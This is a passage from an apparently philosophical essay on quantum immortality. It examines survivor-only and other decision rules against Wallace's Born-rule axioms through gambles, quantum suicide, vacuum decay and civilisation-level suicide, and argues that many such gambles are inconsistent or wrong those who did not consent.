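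With the tie-breakers, the elitist also wants to keep the tails world, so no such conflict can arise. The elitist violates only solution continuity, because it treats each outcome as infinitely better than the one below it. It would give up a world worth 1 for any weight, however small, on a world worth 5, and a world worth 5 for any weight on a world worth 6. An agent can therefore accept the example gamble at any survival weight above zero without ever disagreeing with its later selves.

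The rivalrous future self elitist also wants its best successor to beat the others by as much as possible. Suppose two bets each put a weight of 0.1 on a world worth 5. The other branches get a world worth 4 under the first bet and are empty under the second. The ordinary elitist prefers the first bet, while the rivalrous elitist prefers the second, which kills everyone else. *One world versus many* calls the rivalrous outlook "coherent, if ungenerous", but it violates diachronic consistency, because the people in the other branches would rather have the world worth 4.

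Wanting civilisation to flourish on at least one branch, whatever that branch's weight, sounds more humane. An agent with this goal chooses in the example according to what counts as flourishing. If a world must be worth 3 or more, the present world doesn't qualify but the gamble produces a branch that does, so the agent accepts. If the present world already counts, the agent is satisfied either way, so it is indifferent to destroying that world on branches of weight 0.9.

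An agent that only wants there to be a flourishing world somewhere also has to decide which branches count. If branches that separated long ago count, one of them is probably flourishing already, and the agent has no reason to do anything. If only future branches count, the agent will come into conflict with its later selves. Before a coin toss that leads to two flourishing worlds, it doesn't mind if one of them is later destroyed, but its later self in that world does, because no other flourishing branch lies ahead of it. The rule also breaks solution continuity, since a flourishing world satisfies it however small that world's weight is.

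Freak events make both rules hard to use. Some extremely light branch will contain a world worth 5 whatever the agent does, so the best-branch agent may have no reason to prefer the gamble. *One world versus many* replies that averaging by weight has trouble with light branches too. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ with a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000, and nobody has established how low the utility of destroying the Earth can go. Still, an agent who follows the Born rule can discount a light branch unless the stakes grow as fast as its weight shrinks, while the best-branch agent can't discount a branch for being light.

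### Medians and votes

*One world versus many* also describes agents who use branch weight without averaging. They rank their successors from worst off to best off and use the weights to find a particular successor or to hold an election.

| Strategy | What decides the choice | Example gamble | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median utilitarian | The successor halfway up the ranking | 0 (declines) | Diachronic consistency, solution continuity |
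| 95th-percentile utilitarian | The successor 95 per cent of the way up | 5 (accepts) | Diachronic consistency, solution continuity |
| Future self democrat | A vote among all successors, by weight | Nine-tenths of the vote against (declines) | Ordering |

The democrat declines the gamble only if those who would die can vote. If only the survivors could vote, they would all favour it.

A practical advantage of these strategies is that someone who looks at the median only has to rank outcomes, not put a number on each one, and tiny branches with extreme outcomes hardly affect the result. But the answer can depend on how long a period each decision covers. *One world versus many* describes an offer of money for every second spent standing in a radiation field. If the risk of death is 1 in 5,000 per second, the median successor survives the first second and is richer, so the median utilitarian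 accepts, and accepts again a second later for the same reason. Over an hour, the total risk is about 51 per cent, so the median successor dies and the same person would refuse to sign up for the whole hour.

The elitist doesn't have this problem, and accepts over any period as long as survival has some weight. According to the paper, the radiation case is unusual, and percentile strategies work well enough for ordinary, separate decisions.

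### Fatness and variety

The philosopher David Albert proposed, as a joke with a serious purpose, that an agent should care more about branches in which it is fatter, because there is more of it there. The fatness rule multiplies each branch's weight w by the agent's mass m before averaging the utilities U:

value = (sum of w × m × U) / (sum of w × m)

Mallah cites this rule as evidence that the Born rule is not the only candidate left once branch counting is ruled out. Wallace replies that the rule violates diachronic consistency. Suppose a fair coin leads to worlds worth 4 and 1, and the agent weighs 70 kilograms in both. Under the rule, the bet is worth 2.5, but it would be worth 3 if the successor in the worse world dieted down to 35 kilograms. The agent therefore has a reason to make that successor lose weight, perhaps by hiring what Wallace calls "minders", even though the agent has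 no interest in dieting for its own sake. The successor has no such reason and will resist.

The survivor-only average comes from the formula above, with mass replaced by a number that is 1 in branches where the agent is alive and 0 in branches where it is dead. If destruction leaves nothing of the agent to weigh, the fatness rule even gives the same answer for the example gamble, 5. So a survivor-only agent should also have a reason to interfere with its unlucky successors, though it would want them to die rather than lose mass.

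According to Wallace, the philosopher Adam Elga suggested the variety rule in a seminar in 2004. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what stops the student in a history branch from switching to physics once the branches have separated. If the student would switch, the rule violates diachronic consistency. If not, studying history after such a process is worth more to the student than switching to physics, and a utility function can represent this.

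According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Tim Maudlin has used a similar student against Wallace's axioms, one who wants to study both subjects full-time and uses a quantum coin to do so. The paper argues that anyone who wanted both would probably not be satisfied, because each successor gets one subject and misses the other. In any case, a taste for variety does little to support the example gamble, because an empty branch is hardly another way of living. Variety would also have to add more than 0.5 to the gamble's Born-weighted value of 0.5 to make it worth taking.

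### A conflict between earlier and later selves

The survivor-only rule leads to the same kind of conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. A fair quantum coin leads to branch A or branch B. People in A get a world worth 1 and have nothing to decide. People in B can either safely take a world worth 4, or gamble with a weight of 0.9 on destruction and 0.1 on a world worth 5.

Once the coin has landed, the agent in B compares 4 with 5 and gambles. Before the toss, it has to consider both branches. If B plays safe, everyone survives, and the average is

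0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

If B gambles, the surviving part of B has a weight of only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The survivors in both branches have a total weight of 0.55, so the average is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.55 ≈ 1.36

So before the toss, the agent wants to play safe in B. It would give up 0.2 in every branch to lock the gamble away, since 2.3 is still better than 1.36. Once in B, it would give up another 0.2 to unlock the gamble, since 4.6 is better than 3.8. It would then have given up 0.4 in B and would still gamble, which it could have done without giving up anything.

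This breaks diachronic consistency as Wallace formally states it. The plan to gamble in B and the plan to play safe in B both leave A unchanged, so they are equally good there. In B, the later self strictly prefers to gamble. The axiom exempts null branches, where the agent does not care what happens, but B is not null, because the agent's valuation before the toss is 2.5 or 1.36 depending on the choice made in B. The axiom therefore requires the agent to prefer the plan to gamble in B, but the agent prefers the plan to play safe.

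The preferences conflict because the agent rescales the weights of the surviving branches. If B gambles, A's share of the surviving weight rises from one half to ten elevenths, and the agent treats this as a higher chance of ending up in the poor world. But nothing that happens in B sends anybody to A, and the people in A have the same lives either way.

A follower of the Born rule has no such conflict, because it prefers to play safe in B both before and after the toss. Before the toss, it values the plan to gamble in B at 0.75 and the plan to play safe there at 2.5. Once in B, it values the gamble at 0.5 and the safe world at 4.

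### Destroying the disappointing branches

Suppose instead that the coin leads to a world worth 1 in A and a world worth 4 in B, with no further choices. The survivor-only agent values this at 2.5. Someone offers it a device that would painlessly kill everyone in A. Only B would then have survivors, so the value would rise to 4. The agent should be willing to give up almost 1.5 for the device, although nobody in B gains anything from it.

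With enough such devices, the agent would destroy every branch but the best, because removing a below-average branch raises the average. It would then be much like the agent that cares only about its best branch.

The people in A have no such reason to trigger the device. They would be choosing between a world worth 1 and certain destruction, and the rule can't assign a value to certain destruction, because there are no surviving branches to average over and the formula gives 0/0. Mallah notices a related gap in one of Wallace's earlier proofs, which assumed that some outcome is always possible. If an outcome's probability is its share of the observer's remaining consciousness, that assumption fails when the observer is certain to die.

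A defender of the rule could assign a fixed value to certain destruction, but any such value would break solution continuity. At a survival weight of one in a billion, a gamble is worth 5 if the prize is 5, and 50 if the prize is 50. At a survival weight of exactly zero, both gambles must have the same value, so the value of at least one of them has to jump.

If that number is below 1, the people in A will want to live, and the earlier agent's wish to destroy them violates diachronic consistency. If it is above 1, they will agree to die, and so will anyone else whose world is worth as little as theirs. If the agent refuses to compare certain destruction with living, it violates ordering, which requires a complete ranking. An agent whose later selves want to live would have to make the device automatic, much as Albert's agent hires minders.

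### Whether the theorem covers death

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that immortalists deny oblivion is one of the rewards from which Wallace's proof starts. But his formal definitions do cover oblivion, because the rewards divide up all the possible states of the world, so a destroyed world has to fall under one of them.

Wallace's assumptions about what an agent can do fit death much less well. Under continuation, some further act is available after any act. Under reward availability, the agent can obtain any reward in any branch where it can act. Together they imply that a civilisation that has just destroyed itself could still choose a world worth 5. Wallace also remarks that a branch is null only if it contains no future selves, but he proves that it is null only if its weight is zero. The difference doesn't matter in ordinary bets, but it does in the example gamble,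 where the destroyed part of the future has a weight of 0.9 and no future selves.

The proof may be repairable. It needs someone in the destroyed branches to make further measurements and erase records. The agent could leave a machine to do this, and hardly anyone would care whether it ran. But the repaired proof would still assume that the agent ranks an empty branch against inhabited ones, which an immortalist refuses to do. The paper is right that a theorem of this kind cannot make anyone include oblivion among the outcomes they rank.

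The paper also argues that diachronic consistency may have no definite meaning in cases of survival, because most of the successors are dead and have no preferences. That is a fair point about a destroyed branch, but it doesn't apply to the coin example, where everyone in A and B is alive when B makes its choice and destruction comes only after the last decision. Leaving oblivion off the list therefore changes how the agent ranks plans before the toss, which brings the agent into conflict with a later self who is alive and uses the same rule.

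This is awkward for the paper, which counts consistency over time in favour of immortalism. It argues that people who kept surviving against enormous odds would come to expect survival and keep expecting it, while a mortalist's fear would wear off. Even if that is true, a steady belief in one's survival is different from plans that one's later selves will want to carry out.

### Replies on behalf of the rule

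A defender could tell the agent to choose the best plan before the toss and bind itself to it. In the coin example, B would then take the safe world worth 4, and the conflict would never show in the agent's actions.

But binding makes B's choice depend on how people in A are doing. If A's world were worth 10 instead of 1, the average would be 7 if B played safe and about 9.5 if B gambled, so the best plan would be to gamble. That would be true even if the gamble's prize were only 3, which would give an average of about 9.4. People in B would then have to risk destruction for a world worse than the one they could have by playing safe, because people in A, whom they will never meet, are doing well. The agent also has to choose when to make its plan. Branches separate all the time, so a plan made a century ago includes branches that a plan made today leaves out, and the two may recommend different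 choices.

Binding does not make the agent cautious either. Suppose A and B both have worlds worth 1, and only B will be offered the example gamble. An agent that plans before the toss compares 1 if B declines with (0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.55 ≈ 1.36 if B accepts, so it binds B to accept.

A bolder defence denies that rational agents must be consistent over time. *One world versus many* gives two reasons to doubt this requirement. People's values change, partly because of their own decisions, so diachronic consistency is at best approximate and short-term. A person might also reasonably want one successor to be a king and another a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. This holds even though the two successors will never meet.

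Both points count against Wallace's claim that agency is impossible without the axiom, but neither fits the survivor-only agent very well. Its values do not change between the toss and the choice in B, and unlike the person who wants a king and a beggar, it does not want a particular mixture of lives. It cares only about what its successors will experience, and the choice in B affects only the experiences of people in B. Yet the agent wants one thing for those people before the toss and another afterwards.

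The defender can add that the rescaling barely changes the average for most everyday choices. The conflict becomes serious only when a choice can destroy a large share of the agent's future, as an existential gamble can.

The best reply may be to keep the calculation as an account of what survivors will experience and stop using it to make choices. Both 2.5 and 1.36 are then correct for the two plans in the coin example. When a choice changes who is in a group, the group's average is often accurate without being a reason to make that choice. A hospital can raise the average health of its patients by letting the sickest die, but the higher average gives it no reason to do so.

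The inconsistency shows that an immortalist cannot accept Wallace's axioms for choices among the living and simply leave out the dead. It does not prove that the survivor-only agent is irrational, since the agent can reject the axiom, or that a civilisation should decline the example gamble. The elitist accepts that gamble without any conflict over time, and so does a follower of the Born rule who thinks the prize is more than ten times as good as the present world. To gamble consistently, an agent must hold that the prize is worth losing its civilisation in branches that carry most of the weight, a judgement the survivor-only rule did not require.

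## Which gambles the reasoning could apply to

Suppose a civilisation adopts the survivor-only rule anyway. It still can't use the rule to justify most dangerous choices, because the rule only favours a gamble if some branches contain survivors and those survivors are well off. After popular magazines wrote about quantum suicide, Tegmark received many letters on the subject and posted a note of caution on his website. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes its three conditions:

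- The source of chance must be quantum, so that the person really enters a superposition of dead and alive.
- Death, or at least unconsciousness, must come before the person can become aware of the result.
- The device must be virtually certain to kill the person, not just injure them.

Tegmark added that most accidents and common causes of death clearly don't meet all three conditions. He was writing about one person, and the conditions on speed and certain death are harder to meet for a whole planet.

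### Where the chance comes from

An atom's spin decides the example gamble, but a gamble may not need a laboratory device to qualify. Bruce doubts that the first condition excludes much. Many lotteries draw numbered balls from a tumbling cylinder, where tiny disturbances grow so fast that the position of an electron on the other side of the world soon affects which ball comes out.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability to describe physical events can be traced to quantum fluctuations. Their main model is a set of colliding billiard balls. Quantum mechanics leaves each ball's position and sideways motion slightly uncertain, so the point at which it strikes the next ball is uncertain too, by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That is much smaller than a proton, but each collision multiplies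 it by

1 + 2l / r

where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. With l at 1 metre and r at 2.9 centimetres, the factor is about 70. After eight collisions, the uncertainty is as large as a ball, and quantum chance determines which ball is hit next. Bumper cars need about 25 collisions. Molecules in air and water need less than one.

Albrecht and Phillips then consider a coin toss. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, which they attribute to water molecules jostling the proteins in nerve cells. In a typical toss, that variation is enough to change the coin's rotation by about half a turn, turning heads into tails. They offer this only as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably neglected significant factors. If they are right, a believer in many worlds should think that both results of an ordinary coin toss occur, with roughly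 equal weight.

### Facts that are the same in every branch

Albrecht and Phillips distinguish the probability a theory assigns to an observation from a scientist's initial confidence in the theory. Their argument covers only the first kind of uncertainty, because the second describes the scientist's state of mind.

Sean Carroll suggested to them a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. They replied that the chance in such a bet comes from how people choose which digit to bet on, since the digit itself is fixed. Once two people have agreed to bet on the millionth digit and picked their numbers, the same person wins in practically every branch.

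An untested technology may be like the digit. Suppose engineers have a credence of 0.9 that a new machine will destroy their civilisation as soon as they switch it on, because of an undiscovered law of nature or a design error, and a credence of 0.1 that it will work and produce a world worth 5. The numbers match the example gamble, but this is an unknown-fact gamble because if the machine is fatal, it is fatal in nearly all branches. Similarly, a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer in nearly every branch where somebody runs it.

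The survivor-only rule then has no survivors to average over in the fatal case, so the agent needs another way to value that case. If it scores extinction in every branch at 0, the gamble is worth 0.5, as it is to a believer in a single world, and the agent declines. If it ignores the fatal case, the gamble is worth 5 and the agent accepts. But the immortalist's argument started from the certainty that somebody survives, and this agent is 90 per cent confident that nobody will. A believer in a single world could also ignore the risk of death, so belief in many worlds would no longer be the reason for accepting.

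A fatal machine kills everyone in nearly all branches, but in some branches of very low weight a fuse blows before it starts. The survivor-only agent judges the fatal case entirely by these branches. If the people in them keep the present world, worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and the agent accepts. If the machine instead half-works in those branches and leaves a ruined world worth −10, the gamble is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5 = −8.5, and the agent refuses. The agent's choice therefore depends on how people happen to survive in branches whose total weight may be one in a billion.

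Turchin mentions a real example, the speculation that the particle collider at CERN might end the world and that people survive only in timelines where it breaks down. The collider has since run for years, and if running it were fatal, hardly anyone would have lived to see that.

Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum immortality*, combine both sorts of uncertainty in one example. Someone guesses the tenth digit of π before going to sleep, and seven coins are flipped during the night. Suppose that the flips are quantum events, and that the sleeper dies unless the guess is right or all seven coins land heads. A right guess saves her in every branch. A wrong guess leaves her alive in branches with a weight of 1/128. Since she has a survivor either way, an immortalist is certain that she will wake, and so waking tells her nothing about the digit. She should still think her guess has a 1 in 10 chance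 of being right. Someone who treats weight as probability would instead conclude, on waking, that the guess was probably right:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93

Without the coins, a wrong guess would leave no survivors, and even someone who believes in quantum immortality could not be sure of waking. Miller and Turchin are interested in people who hold this belief and also expect AI to destroy humanity. If these people survive, they may have been very lucky, or the danger may have been small.

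We don't know whether many worlds is true. In *Quantum versus logical bombs*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter imagines humanity spread over ten planets and asks whether losing nine of them for certain is ethically different from taking a 9/10 chance of losing everyone, where the result depends on a fact of logic. Another replies that comparing a quantum bomb to the loss of nine planets assumes many worlds is true. If there is only one world, a quantum trigger is an ordinary random trigger and may kill everyone.

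So a survivor-only agent that isn't certain of many worlds has to consider the possibility that the example gamble will leave no survivors anywhere. If p is its credence in many worlds and it scores total extinction at 0, the gamble is worth

p × 5 + (1 − p) × 0.5

which is more than 1 whenever p is above about 11 per cent. If it scores total extinction at −100, it needs a credence of about 96 per cent. The agent therefore can't avoid comparing extinction with being alive, even when the gamble is a perfect quantum one.

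### Survivors in a ruined world

So far, the example gamble has killed everyone in the doomed branches. Now suppose that in a share q of those branches some people survive, in a ruined world worth −10. The survivor-only value becomes

(0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × q × (−10)) / (0.1 + 0.9 × q)

The Born-weighted value is just the top line.

| Share of doomed branches left in ruin (q) | Share of surviving weight in ruin | Survivor-only value | Born-weighted value |
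|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | 3.8 | 0.41 |
| 4 per cent | 26 per cent | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The present world is worth 1, so the survivor-only agent stops accepting the gamble when q reaches about 4 per cent. Its valuation falls much faster than the Born-weighted one because it excludes the dead, so ruined branches make up a large share of what remains. When nobody dies, the two valuations are the same.

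The cut-off depends on how bad ruin is and on the weight of the winning branch. If a ruined world were worth 0, the agent would accept whenever fewer than about 44 per cent of the doomed branches left survivors. When destruction was complete, the survivor-only agent would accept even a winning weight of one in a million. With ruin at −10, it would accept that weight only if fewer than about one in 2.75 million of the doomed branches left survivors.

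Bruce makes a similar calculation for one person who buys a lottery ticket and connects himself to a machine designed to kill him if he loses. The ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of maiming him instead of killing him, he is a million times more likely to end up poor and maimed than rich and unharmed. For him to be a hundred times more likely to end up rich than maimed, the machine would have to fail less than once in 10 billion uses. Bruce doubts that any comparable machine has ever been that reliable.

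Repetition makes this worse, and Turchin warns that after a few attempts most survivors will be injured. In Tegmark's ten-round experiment, suppose 1 per cent of the shots injure the observer instead of killing her, and she stops if she is injured. The branches where she is injured then have a total weight of about 0.01, compared with about 0.001 for the branch where she is unharmed.

An agent that follows the rule should therefore prefer dangers that either kill completely or do no harm. Turchin gives the example of a cancer patient who believes in this sort of immortality and must choose between slow chemotherapy and risky surgery that will end in either death or remission. He says the patient would be rational to choose the surgery. A civilisation that reasoned this way would fear a long war more than a device that might end everything at once, even if the expected destruction from the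 device were much greater.

Few known dangers are certain to leave no survivors. Turchin thinks a third world war would most likely leave some. For a gamble on such a war, q, the chance that a loss leaves survivors, could be close to 100 per cent, and the survivor-only agent would have almost as much reason to decline as anyone else.

### David Lewis's fear

David Lewis found one consequence of many worlds terrifying, and it also involves ruined survivors. Bruce illustrates it with someone who steps in front of a truck. A freak movement of molecules that only just keeps the person alive is far more likely than one that leaves them unharmed, so nearly all the surviving versions of the person are crippled. Lewis concluded that someone who believes in many worlds should expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He compared this to the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*,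 who grow old and infirm but can't die.

When someone at a seminar asked Deutsch whether he feared this, he said no, because in most of the branches where he lived a very long time, medicine would have advanced and he would be reasonably healthy. This is an argument that q is small, since healthy survivors would carry far more weight than ruined ones. Bruce was not entirely reassured, because better medicine in other branches doesn't help someone who has already been hit by a truck.

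According to Bruce, Tegmark answers that consciousness fades gradually, so a person can die that way even if they can't die all at once. Wallace similarly says that a small group of neurons can continue on a branch where the rest of the brain has been destroyed.

The philosopher István Aranyosi accepted Lewis's premises for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. According to Turchin, Aranyosi gave three reasons in a 2012 paper. First, a person should expect to avoid the accident altogether, because the branching that matters is the last one before they lose consciousness, not the last one before death. Second, a badly damaged brain is less able to suffer. Third, people who come out of a coma usually don't remember it, so the most anyone has to fear is an extremely brief moment of painful awareness. Turchin replies that some terrible conditions leave people conscious, including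 cancer, depression and locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake but almost completely paralysed.

In *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, Lenart (2019) blames Lewis's conclusion on a mistake about which future people count as oneself. He combines Lewis's view that a person extends through time with Robert Nozick's theory that a person's later self is whoever continues them most closely. He argues that combining them removes the tiny expectation of eternal misery from the histories of most people.

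None of these replies does much to remove the danger of gambling with a civilisation. The appeal to fading consciousness doesn't help if the civilisation is ruined but its people remain fully conscious. Nozick's theory might allow an agent to say that the ruined civilisation is not its own successor, but the people in it would suffer just as much. It is also unclear whether a world five times better than the present one would be a closer continuation of it than the ruins would.

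### Between branching and finding out

Tegmark requires his quantum gun to fire well within a hundredth of a second of the measurement, so that the observer can't notice the result. Light travels only about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so no single trigger could kill everyone on Earth that quickly. News can't travel faster than light either, so people far away might still die without warning, but only if the destruction reached them as soon as the news did.

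Bruce takes the reasoning to an extreme by imagining that everyone in the world wears connected skull-caps, which painlessly destroy the planet as soon as anyone is unhappy. This would supposedly guarantee the human race everlasting bliss. But the caps react to unhappiness, so somebody has already felt it in every branch where the planet is destroyed, and the arrangement fails the condition on speed however fast the caps work.

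Keeping the result secret does not solve the problem. Bruce imagines that the lottery has been drawn, but the machine will not act until a text message arrives a few minutes later. The person connected to it avoids learning the result. Bruce says he would still be terrified and would want to spend those minutes under deep anaesthesia.

Philosophers call it self-locating uncertainty when a person knows what every branch contains but not which branch they are on. The physicist Lev Vaidman devised a harmless example to explain how probability could make sense in many worlds. Tegmark describes a version in which somebody moves a sleeping observer's bed to one of two identical rooms, depending on a quantum result. On waking, each of her successors can say that she has a 50 per cent chance of being in the first room. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* explains that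 a statement about a quantum result has to be read as a statement about "this world", because other results occur in other worlds.

Suppose the example gamble destroys the losing branches an hour after the measurement, and nobody looks at the result. During that hour, the doomed branches contain living successors, so an immortalist can't ignore them. Everyone waiting should be 90 per cent confident of being doomed, and the agent should expect this before taking the gamble.

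The philosopher Charles Sebens has argued that the interval between the branching and death matters even if it is too short for anyone to have a thought, because a survivor can still ask afterwards how confident she should have been, during that interval, that she would live. If he is right, Tegmark's condition isn't strict enough, because death would have to come at the same moment as the branching. No gun could do this, since the bullet takes time to arrive.

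*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that there may not be a definite interval between branching and observation. From the observer's point of view, it may be reasonable to treat looking at the result as the measurement, with the detector and everything around it in superposition until then. Even so, the people waiting out the hour could not conclude from this that they are safe. The paper's main example of a death with no such interval is vacuum decay.

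### Vacuum decay

The vacuum is the state of space when it contains no particles, and it may not be the state with the lowest possible energy. Our region of space could be in a "false vacuum", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill, and could remain there for an extremely long time. A random quantum fluctuation might then produce a bubble of lower-energy vacuum. A very small bubble would collapse, because its wall would take more energy to create than its interior released. A large enough bubble would expand at practically the speed of light and almost certainly kill everything in its path. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* cites 1974 work on such bubbles by the physicists Kobzarev, Okun and Voloshin.

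Vacuum decay comes closer to meeting Tegmark's conditions than any other known danger. A bubble of the new vacuum forms by quantum chance. No warning could arrive before it, and it would leave no injured survivors.

It may also remove the interval, depending on how branches separate. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a hypothetical bubble that formed five billion light years away and is about to reach us. If branching happens everywhere at once, we have been on a doomed branch since the bubble formed, without knowing it. If branching spreads outwards no faster than light, our branch will divide only when the bubble arrives. According to the paper, Sebens and Carroll hold that there is no fact about which description is correct. The paper assumes that branching spreads outwards, in which case death and branching coincide.

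That assumption makes a large difference to an immortalist, who has nothing to fear on one description and may already be doomed on the other. It makes no difference to someone who follows the Born rule. If the bubble destroys branches with a total weight of 0.9, they expect to die with a probability of 0.9 on either description.

Vacuum decay is a danger rather than a gamble, since nobody knows how to cause it or gain anything from it. The benefit in the paper's example comes from hypothetical reactors that create the bubbles. Whether our vacuum is false is also the same in every branch that shares our laws of physics. But even if it is false and the reactors are very dangerous, each bubble forms by quantum chance, so there will always be some branch, however low its weight, in which no bubble has formed and everyone is unharmed.

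## From one person to a civilisation

One objection to quantum suicide is that it leaves the gambler's family and friends bereaved. This doesn't apply to a bubble of new vacuum, which would kill them too. But the gamble would still kill everyone in the branches that carry most of the weight, including people who never agreed to it.

### Sixteen players and one pot

Christian Szegedy proposed a game for sixteen players in *Quantum Russian Roulette*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Each player pays $50,000 and receives a different four-digit binary code. A drug puts them into a deep sleep, and the organiser flips a quantum coin four times. The player whose code comes up wakes with the whole $800,000, and the organiser painlessly kills the other fifteen. Szegedy assumes that none of them has a family or very good friends. He says each player will experience only going into a room and waking up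 $750,000 richer. He asks readers for moral or logical reasons not to play.

The game makes no money on average, even ignoring the deaths. Each player wins $800,000 with a weight of 1/16, which comes to $50,000, the price of entry. One commenter says that the game at best redistributes utility among a player's future selves, in a way most people would consider unjust. The deaths don't help the winners either. If the organiser woke everybody up, each winner would be just as rich, and the losers would be $50,000 poorer but alive. This objection doesn't apply to the example gamble, where the civilisation can't have the prize without the destruction.

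Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that the expected-utility sum is the same with one world or many. On his view, the sum has no term for the appealing thought that each person survives in some world, so the organiser might as well use a digit of π to choose the survivor.

Szegedy replied that he does have such a term, because he gives a large negative value to dying in every branch. If a digit of π decided the game, the same fifteen people would die in practically all branches, while the quantum coin leaves each of them alive in some branches. Wanting to avoid death in every branch is a coherent reason to prefer the coin to the digit, but it isn't a reason to play, because refusing to play also avoids that outcome.

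A response on the same forum, *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, traces the game's appeal to a belief in one unbroken thread of experience. The post represents this belief as a tree of a person's successors, in which some are "really me" and the rest are zombies. Anyone who is really me has exactly one successor who is too, and zombies have only zombies as successors. If experience worked this way, killing every successor but one would simply make the survivor the one who is really me. The post rejects the picture because whatever brain process makes someone an "I" can have identical duplicates.

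Two comments on the response show why the thread is awkward. In one, the organiser freezes all the players before flipping the coins and later revives only the winner, so nobody is experiencing anything while the branches divide. In the other, a quantum coin decides at 8:00 whether water will rise through a locked room at a foot a minute. At 7:59 the prisoner should expect even odds of being waist-deep at 8:03. It seems that an immortalist prisoner should also be certain of walking out dry at 8:15, although nearly every version of the prisoner who is wet at 8:03 will have drowned by then.

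Szegedy's game also goes wrong if many people play it. If everybody joins a group of sixteen, each winner wakes in a world that has lost fifteen-sixteenths of its people. A commenter points out that production would collapse and the winners would probably end up poorer in real terms. If people gamble separately, the population shrinks further with every round. After ten rounds at even odds, a city of a million people would have about a thousand left, and each of them would have lost nearly everyone they knew. Turchin makes the same objection and adds that money would lose its value.

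### One trigger for everyone

In his 2008 essay "Civilization-level quantum suicide", Paul Almond suggested that a whole civilisation could commit quantum suicide together. As Turchin describes it, the civilisation hopes to get an outcome it needs without leaving survivors who have lost part of their society. Because a single quantum event determines whether everyone lives or dies, each surviving branch contains the entire population.

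Almond had also called quantum suicide a possible "universal problem solver". Suppose a civilisation needs a secret key of 100 binary digits. A quantum device picks one of about 10³⁰ possible keys at random, a computer tests it, and a bomb destroys the civilisation if the key is wrong. The only intended survivors have the right key, in a branch with a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰. Commenters on *Quantum Russian Roulette* discuss a variation for problems such as finding the best possible design, where no single test can show that a guess is right. The chance of survival would rise with the quality of the guess, so the best designs would have most of the surviving weight.

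In the branch where the device picks the right key, it would have done so without the bomb, so a civilisation that left the bomb out would have the same success there and also survive in every other branch. A civilisation that includes the bomb relies on it failing less than about once in 10³⁰ uses. Otherwise, most survivors will be people with a wrong key and a broken bomb. If no key works, the only survivors will be people whose bomb failed.

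Turchin worries that when the surviving branches have very low weight, unusual ways of surviving become more likely than the intended one. He suggests that the survivors might be inside a simulation run by a hostile civilisation far more advanced than their own. That example relies on Nick Bostrom's speculative argument that a significant share of civilisations may be simulations, but the general worry doesn't.

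### People who did not agree

Szegedy's players all chose to play. A civilisation also contains children, people who don't believe in many worlds, and believers who still mind dying in most future branches. If the gamble were restricted to volunteers, their relatives would survive to mourn them. The gamble leaves no mourners only if it includes everyone who might mourn, even those who refuse to take part.

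A gamble that could end a civilisation can wrong people even though the winners will be pleased and the losers will be unable to complain, because the people who object are alive when the gamblers decide. A person killed painlessly in their sleep can't complain afterwards either, and few people would excuse the killing for that reason.

An immortalist could reply that every objector will certainly have a successor in a world worth 5. This doesn't satisfy a mother who wants her daughter to grow up, because even an immortalist may count the destroyed branches in full when valuing other people's lives. An immortalist who accepts a risk for themselves also has no grounds for imposing it on neighbours who don't share that attitude.

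Consent could remove this objection if everyone really gave it. But even if everyone alive agreed, the generations who would have been born in the destroyed branches could not, and consent would not reduce the loss of weight.

### A silent sky

The galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have spread across it, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. According to Turchin, Almond thought that civilisation-level quantum suicide could explain this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox. In this explanation, advanced civilisations become convinced of many worlds, discover a gamble with an enormous prize and almost no chance of survival, and take it. They experience only the branches where they win, but in branches carrying nearly all the weight, everyone else sees them disappear.

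The arithmetic works if all civilisations gamble this way. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each take a gamble with a survival weight of one in a million. The branches in which any of them wins have a total weight of about one in a thousand, so an observer elsewhere should expect to see no winners. To that observer, a lost gamble would look like a fatal industrial accident.

But a single civilisation with other values could still fill the sky. If it cared how much of the total weight contained flourishing life, it would decline the gamble and spread in the ordinary way. Suppose each of the 1,000 civilisations independently has a 1 per cent chance of having such values. The chance that all 1,000 gamble is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Turchin likewise rejects the explanation because it is unlikely that every civilisation would choose something so risky.

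The same difficulty arises within a civilisation. Anyone who lives beyond the reach of the destruction can refuse to take part and will inherit whatever is left. Repeated gambles would leave a population increasingly made up of non-gamblers. They would also have watched every earlier attempt fail, and might reasonably conclude that the inventors had made a mistake and the prize didn't exist.

A defender could reply that the remaining people might become cautious enough to stay near home and hide. That is possible, but then their caution explains the silence in the branches where they exist. A gamble that reached far enough to leave no dissenters would avoid this problem, though astronomers might expect to notice destruction on that scale.

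### The reactors that keep destroying the world

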